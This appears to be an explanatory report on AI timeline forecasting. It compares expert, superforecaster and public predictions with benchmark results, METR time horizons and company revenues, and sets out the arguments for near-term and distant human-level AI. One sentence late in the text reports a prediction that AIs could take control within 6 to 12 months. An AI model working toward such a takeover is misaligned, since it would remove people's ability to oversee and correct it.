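A reader of the institute's article pointed out that this test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is √(0.33 × 0.67/15), or about 12 percentage points. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages. But the forecast for 2026 was still too low, whether the score was 33% or the 53% that Todd gives for the end of 2025.

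The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon looked too low within weeks. An 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
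|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two forecasts. Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

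The experts' forecast for the end of the year implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or one doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's 2025 estimate of the long-run trend. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. It also reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set, but that figure is for a 50% success rate, so it isn't comparable with the 80% horizons in the table.

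The eight-hour forecasts look too late even without the faster trend. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, that would happen in early 2027, a year before the superforecasters' date and three years before the experts'.

LEAP's forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, writes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. They underestimated progress again, but by much less than in mathematics.

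### One year ahead

People who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts for 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public. These are the junior AI professionals, already mentioned, whose typical 50% date for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
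|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
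| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for two of the five test scores were almost exactly right, and only the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was far off. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters expected companies to avoid publicising high scores on that test.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey gave them a starting figure that included an outdated number for OpenAI's revenue, from August 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that even if they had tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have predicted only about $19 billion. By contrast, they greatly overestimated public concern.

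The survey's participants expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. By comparison, Todd, who was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach only 32% by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score reached 94% in September 2026.

Forecasters have overestimated some kinds of progress. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, analyzed by Open Philanthropy, participants expected too little progress on tests of AI ability but too much growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters did not overestimate revenue in 2025, however. Alexander cites an analysis in which Metaculus forecasts clearly beat a mechanical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, on 56 questions about AI, although by less than on the site's questions as a whole.

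### Who has done best?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been good forecasts of the next six to eighteen months.

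Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers took as an extreme scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

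Like other forecasters, Todd mostly erred by underestimating progress. In March 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

Todd's ranking deserves some caution because it covers a short period in which progress sped up, which makes anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress look skilled. Company leaders also make many imprecise statements, so their score depends on which ones a judge picks. Groups can also learn. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon to arrive two years earlier than the experts did, the reverse of what the ranking would suggest.

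### Should the distant date move too?

If researchers greatly overestimated how long AI would take to master particular tasks, they may also have overestimated how long it will take to master all of them. The simplest correction is to shorten their forecast for human-level AI by the same proportion. In 2023, they expected it to take 24 years. If it takes half that time, it will arrive in 2035.

Nobody has found a single proportional correction that fits all the tasks. AI took about three years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, compared with a forecast of 27. Applying that ratio to the 24-year forecast for HLMI gives less than three years (24 × 3/27), which would have put HLMI in the middle of 2026. That correction has already failed, because machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Using the laundry forecasts instead would push the date later. In Levermore's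 grading, both factors of 1.5 made the forecasts worse.

A second difficulty comes from the definition. HLMI requires every task, so it arrives only with the slowest one:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If machines master nine tasks twenty years ahead of forecast and a tenth on time, in 2047, HLMI still arrives in 2047 because it requires all ten. The early successes in text, code and mathematics would then be weak evidence of when HLMI will arrive, particularly if the last tasks involve physical work, where progress had been slower than expected.

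This argument depends on knowing which tasks AI will master last, and researchers have been poor judges of that. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in 2050, three years after HLMI. These forecasts are inconsistent, since HLMI covers every task, but they show that researchers considered such problems among the hardest tasks for AI. AI has now solved one such problem, but it still cannot do some ordinary manual jobs.

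So the misses are evidence for a date earlier than 2047. At least some respondents presumably gave late dates for HLMI because they thought machines would need decades to reason at the level of research mathematicians, and that reason no longer applies. How much earlier the date should be depends on how much of each respondent's expected wait was due to mathematics and how much to tasks like surgery or house wiring, but respondents weren't asked about this.

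The 2025 forecasts allow a more direct test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that participants expected HLMI around 2030 and were about right on the test scores, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups could predict next year's scores and still disagree about how far high scores are from human-level AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about what the tests measure, so a year of accurate score forecasts can't show which of them is right.

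## Why do experts still disagree about the date?

Experts can agree on how AI systems will score on tests next year and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, even when they use the same definition and have the same information.

### How far apart are they?

The ranges that Adamczewski found in the merged 2023 answers, such as 1% to 60% for 2048, are wide partly because they combine HLMI and FAOL answers. The table below separates the two questions and covers only people who gave probabilities for fixed years, so everyone in a row answered the same question in the same format. About 70% of the answers lie between the low and high figures.

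| Event | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2043 | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI by 2063 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL by 2043 | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL by 2073 | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Machines can do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 | 10% | 50% | 98% |

The experts disagreed even more about retail sales, a single, familiar job, than about HLMI. LEAP's experts disagreed almost as widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, an event that is even easier to recognise. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. The vagueness of "human-level AI" therefore can't be the main reason experts disagree.

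The average FAOL curve, which reaches 50% in the 2110s, is misleading because few respondents held a view close to it. Their answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Respondents' real views are probably somewhat less extreme than these clusters suggest, because the fitted gamma curves often turn a fairly confident answer into near-certainty.

### Do experts have settled opinions?

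Wording has a large effect on the answers, so many respondents may have improvised them. If so, some of the spread is noise, and the same people might give different answers a month later.

LEAP provides a partial test. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, repeating a question from nine months earlier. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

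Most panelists therefore have a fairly stable general outlook. But one point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so a panelist could change their mind a good deal and still count as stable. LEAP members also answer questions about AI every month, so they have more practice than a typical ESPAI respondent.

Experts' answers to the same question vary more than the median shifts when the question changes. Changing the answer format raises the median chance of HLMI by 2043 from 30% to 50%, a shift of 20 percentage points. Asking about FAOL instead lowers it from 30% to 2%, a shift of 28 points. But the middle 70% of answers to the identical HLMI question span 71 points. Some of that spread must be noise. Still, it seems likely that most respondents had a real leaning towards early or late dates, and that the question helped determine which date they wrote down.

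### The case for a few years

People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly base their forecasts on AI speeding up its own development. AI already writes code and helps with experiments at the companies that build it. Better AI can do more of this work, which produces better AI sooner, so they expect more progress in the next two years than in the last two. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described this loop in 2024 and thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years.

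The AI Futures Project makes the same argument in more detail, and its members now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their argument can hold even if some forecasts are late. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stretch, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. But they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay that stretch further unless AI's own contribution made up the difference.

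This mechanism also makes forecasts of exact dates unreliable, as its supporters admit. Mowshowitz writes that with exponential growth "small changes in how fast things accelerate can become dramatic differences" in when things happen.

### The case for mid-century

Many experts who give dates around 2050 accept that AI is progressing quickly but think it still lacks something essential. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models trained to predict the next word can't reach human level because they have no internal model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no real capacity to plan. He said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues say that people who expect a change of method give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

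If human-level AI requires a discovery that nobody has made, its date is hard to predict from trends. Suppose the discovery has a 3% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has happened within n years is:

P(n) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

This gives about 11% after 4 years and 52% after 24 years. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance after 4 years and 50% after 24, so their average forecast is close to what a person with this simple belief would say. (The match doesn't show that any of them reasoned this way.)

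The same model gives a more charitable explanation of why human-level AI always seems to be a few decades away. If the chance of it arriving stays at 3% a year, a forecaster who has already waited ten years should still put the chance of it arriving in the next 23 years at about 50%. The forecast date therefore keeps moving later without the forecaster having made a mistake. But the 3% is a guess, and large advances in AI ought to change it.

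### The case for a century or never

Few prominent researchers publicly defend a date in the next century, so the best evidence that experts hold this view comes from anonymous answers. Half of the people asked for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2073 gave 10% or less, and at least 15% gave zero.

Some experts argue that AI is improving at the wrong thing. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce fluent text by matching patterns in their training data without understanding any of it. On this view, more fluent text is not a step towards human intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus had similarly argued against earlier AI that much of human skill comes from having a body and dealing with real situations, and that people can't write this skill down as rules. Modern systems weaken part of his argument because they learn from examples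 instead of written rules, but most of those examples are still text and images rather than physical experience.

Sarma and colleagues describe a further version of scepticism, in which current systems fall short of human-level AI and can't invent the methods that would reach it. Progress would then depend on human insight, and automating research would not speed up the discovery of those methods.

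The definition of FAOL also supports late dates, because a single job that remains unautomated is enough to prevent it. A respondent could expect AI to transform medicine, law and science by 2040 and still reasonably give FAOL almost no chance by 2073.

Some well-known sceptics don't belong in this group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, because firms need time to reorganise and regulators need time to approve new uses. Someone can believe that and still expect the technology itself to exist soon.

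### Can current methods get there?

In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive, though people often cite it as evidence against early dates. A researcher could think that AGI needs one new idea and expect someone to have that idea next year.

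It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through a problem before answering. If "scaling" means training larger models on more text, then people who said companies would also need other methods were right. In March 2025 Todd predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, extra computing power when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working as of October 2026.

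The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder for sceptics to explain. If current systems could only recombine what they had read, they should not have been able to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current methods, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

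However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. A program can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones work. No program can check a business strategy or a school reform that way. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that current methods can produce new ideas, but weaker evidence that they can do so where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

A shortage of training data could also limit progress. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated text may be able to replace it, particularly in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

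Sarma and colleagues would settle the question by looking at models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these models can handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and very long tasks, LeCun's side should forecast earlier dates. If they remain unreliable despite far more computing power, the people who expect AGI within a few years should forecast later ones. Higher scores on existing tests won't settle the question, because both sides expect them. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has understood a new problem or is relying on similar ones from its training.

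### Will AI speed up AI research?

ESPAI asked about this directly in 2023. The question set out an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts received 299 answers on how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
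|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Other respondents had to assume that HLMI exists. Their median answer gave a 20% chance that it would make technological progress dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for 2016, except that the last was 50%. Researchers' date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period, so they seem to have changed their minds about when it will arrive but not about what will follow.

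These questions concern what happens after AI can do nearly all research. The date of human-level AI depends more on whether AI that does part of the research already speeds up the rest, and ESPAI didn't include a question about that.

The main objection is that some parts of research take time however good the programmers are. Let b be the share of the work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a large training run, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up everything else. Then:

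overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If b is one half, even infinitely fast programmers only double the pace. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require AI to make the programming half of the work about 5.7 times faster. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider the 1.7-fold speed-up they estimated for Anthropic much more important than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. They don't use this formula, however. People also disagree about the true value of b.

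The estimate is uncertain because it rests on METR's rough figures, and reports from staff may not be a reliable way to check it. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

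The safety researcher Paul Christiano has long argued that AI progress would be gradual. In an influential account from 2018, he expected AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought AIs could take control within 6 to 12 months. This prediction can be consistent with his gradual account, in which a modest speed-up comes just before a dramatic one.

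Those who expect persistent bottlenecks should forecast earlier dates if progress keeps speeding up in 2027, especially at companies that haven't greatly increased their computing power. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If companies pass that point and progress returns to its old rate, those who expect a rapid feedback loop will need to explain why it didn't happen.

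### Will physical work and rare tasks hold out?

In 2023, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expected AI to have at least an even chance of doing 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. Wiring a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem were among the few they expected to take longer. Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, while house wiring is still done by electricians.

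People who expect human-level AI soon tend either to assume that superhuman AI will solve robotics quickly or to leave physical work out of their definition. Others reply that a robot has to learn from the real world, where experiments take time, break equipment and sometimes hurt people. A superhuman AI might need less of this experience than human engineers do, but there is no evidence yet of how much less.

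Unusual situations are a related problem, and they also affect office work. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as "jagged" because they could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic mistakes in long tasks. Failing to recover from mistakes is especially damaging, because an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

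Sceptics can use this arithmetic to argue that impressive systems may be far from dependable. But those who expect human-level AI soon can point out that raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate to 90%, so a system that seems hopeless at long jobs may need only a small improvement to do them well.

A robot that could wire an unfamiliar old house to a professional standard would be strong evidence for earlier dates, because the job requires dexterity and improvisation within strict rules. If AI outperformed the best human researchers for several years but robots still couldn't do such jobs, that would be evidence for later dates.

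### Should forecasters trust the recent trend?

People draw different conclusions even from the same chart, METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. One LEAP panelist wrote that if the trend holds, by 2030 AI will be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months, and gave this as a reason to expect the moderate scenario rather than the rapid one. A reader of LEAP's report replied that the chart isn't significant evidence about AGI.

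METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The table extrapolates from that figure to give the year in which the horizon would reach various lengths, counting a work-year as 2,000 hours.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3 work-years | 2029 | 2032 |
| 30 work-years | 2030 | 2034 |

Requiring AI to manage tasks thirty times as long delays the forecast by only about a year and a half at the faster rate, or three years at the slower one. So anyone who accepts that the trend will continue, and that managing tasks of roughly that length is enough to automate coding, has to expect that automation well before 2050. Those who give mid-century dates for human-level AI must expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that success on these tasks is weak evidence of how well AI will do the rest of human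 work.

Both positions are defensible. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. That spring, Kokotajlo had cut the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. That judgment may have been sensible, but it didn't follow from METR's measurements. Lifland and colleagues add that people disagree strongly about whether the growth will speed up, which can lead to very different dates.

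The alternative is to assume that unusually fast progress will return to a more normal rate, as it often does in other fields. Todd's forecasts in early 2025 were too low partly because he assumed this. He also describes a subtler mistake, which is to expect a test score to rise by the same number of points each time. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so people who see only a two-point gain will expect too little next time.

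One period of fast progress can't show that extending trends is always the better method. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up research. Several more doublings at METR's faster rate would make a slowdown less plausible. A year or two of little growth, despite continued spending, would support those who expect a return to normal.

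### Does discussion narrow the gap?

Discussion has done little so far to bring experts together, so they probably don't disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks debated for months and still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI.

In 2023 Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tried a more focused approach with 22 people. A group worried about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

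The second project, by Rosenberg and colleagues, also asked how likely a wider range of severe harms was over the next thousand years. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%. Their estimates were much closer over this longer period, which suggests that a good part of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harms.

LEAP asks its members to explain their forecasts, and in the first three surveys experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of reasons. Panelists sometimes made similar forecasts for different reasons. In late 2025 they broadly expected AI companies to become more valuable and to build many more data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some attributed the high valuations and rapid building to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in far more revenue without more staff. People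 with similar forecasts for 2030 could therefore hold opposite views about what comes afterwards.

New evidence has changed some minds faster than debate did. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project and Christiano revised their forecasts within days, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain, and he is impatient even with those who changed their minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. But the companies have an interest in being believed, so it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside evaluator's own findings.
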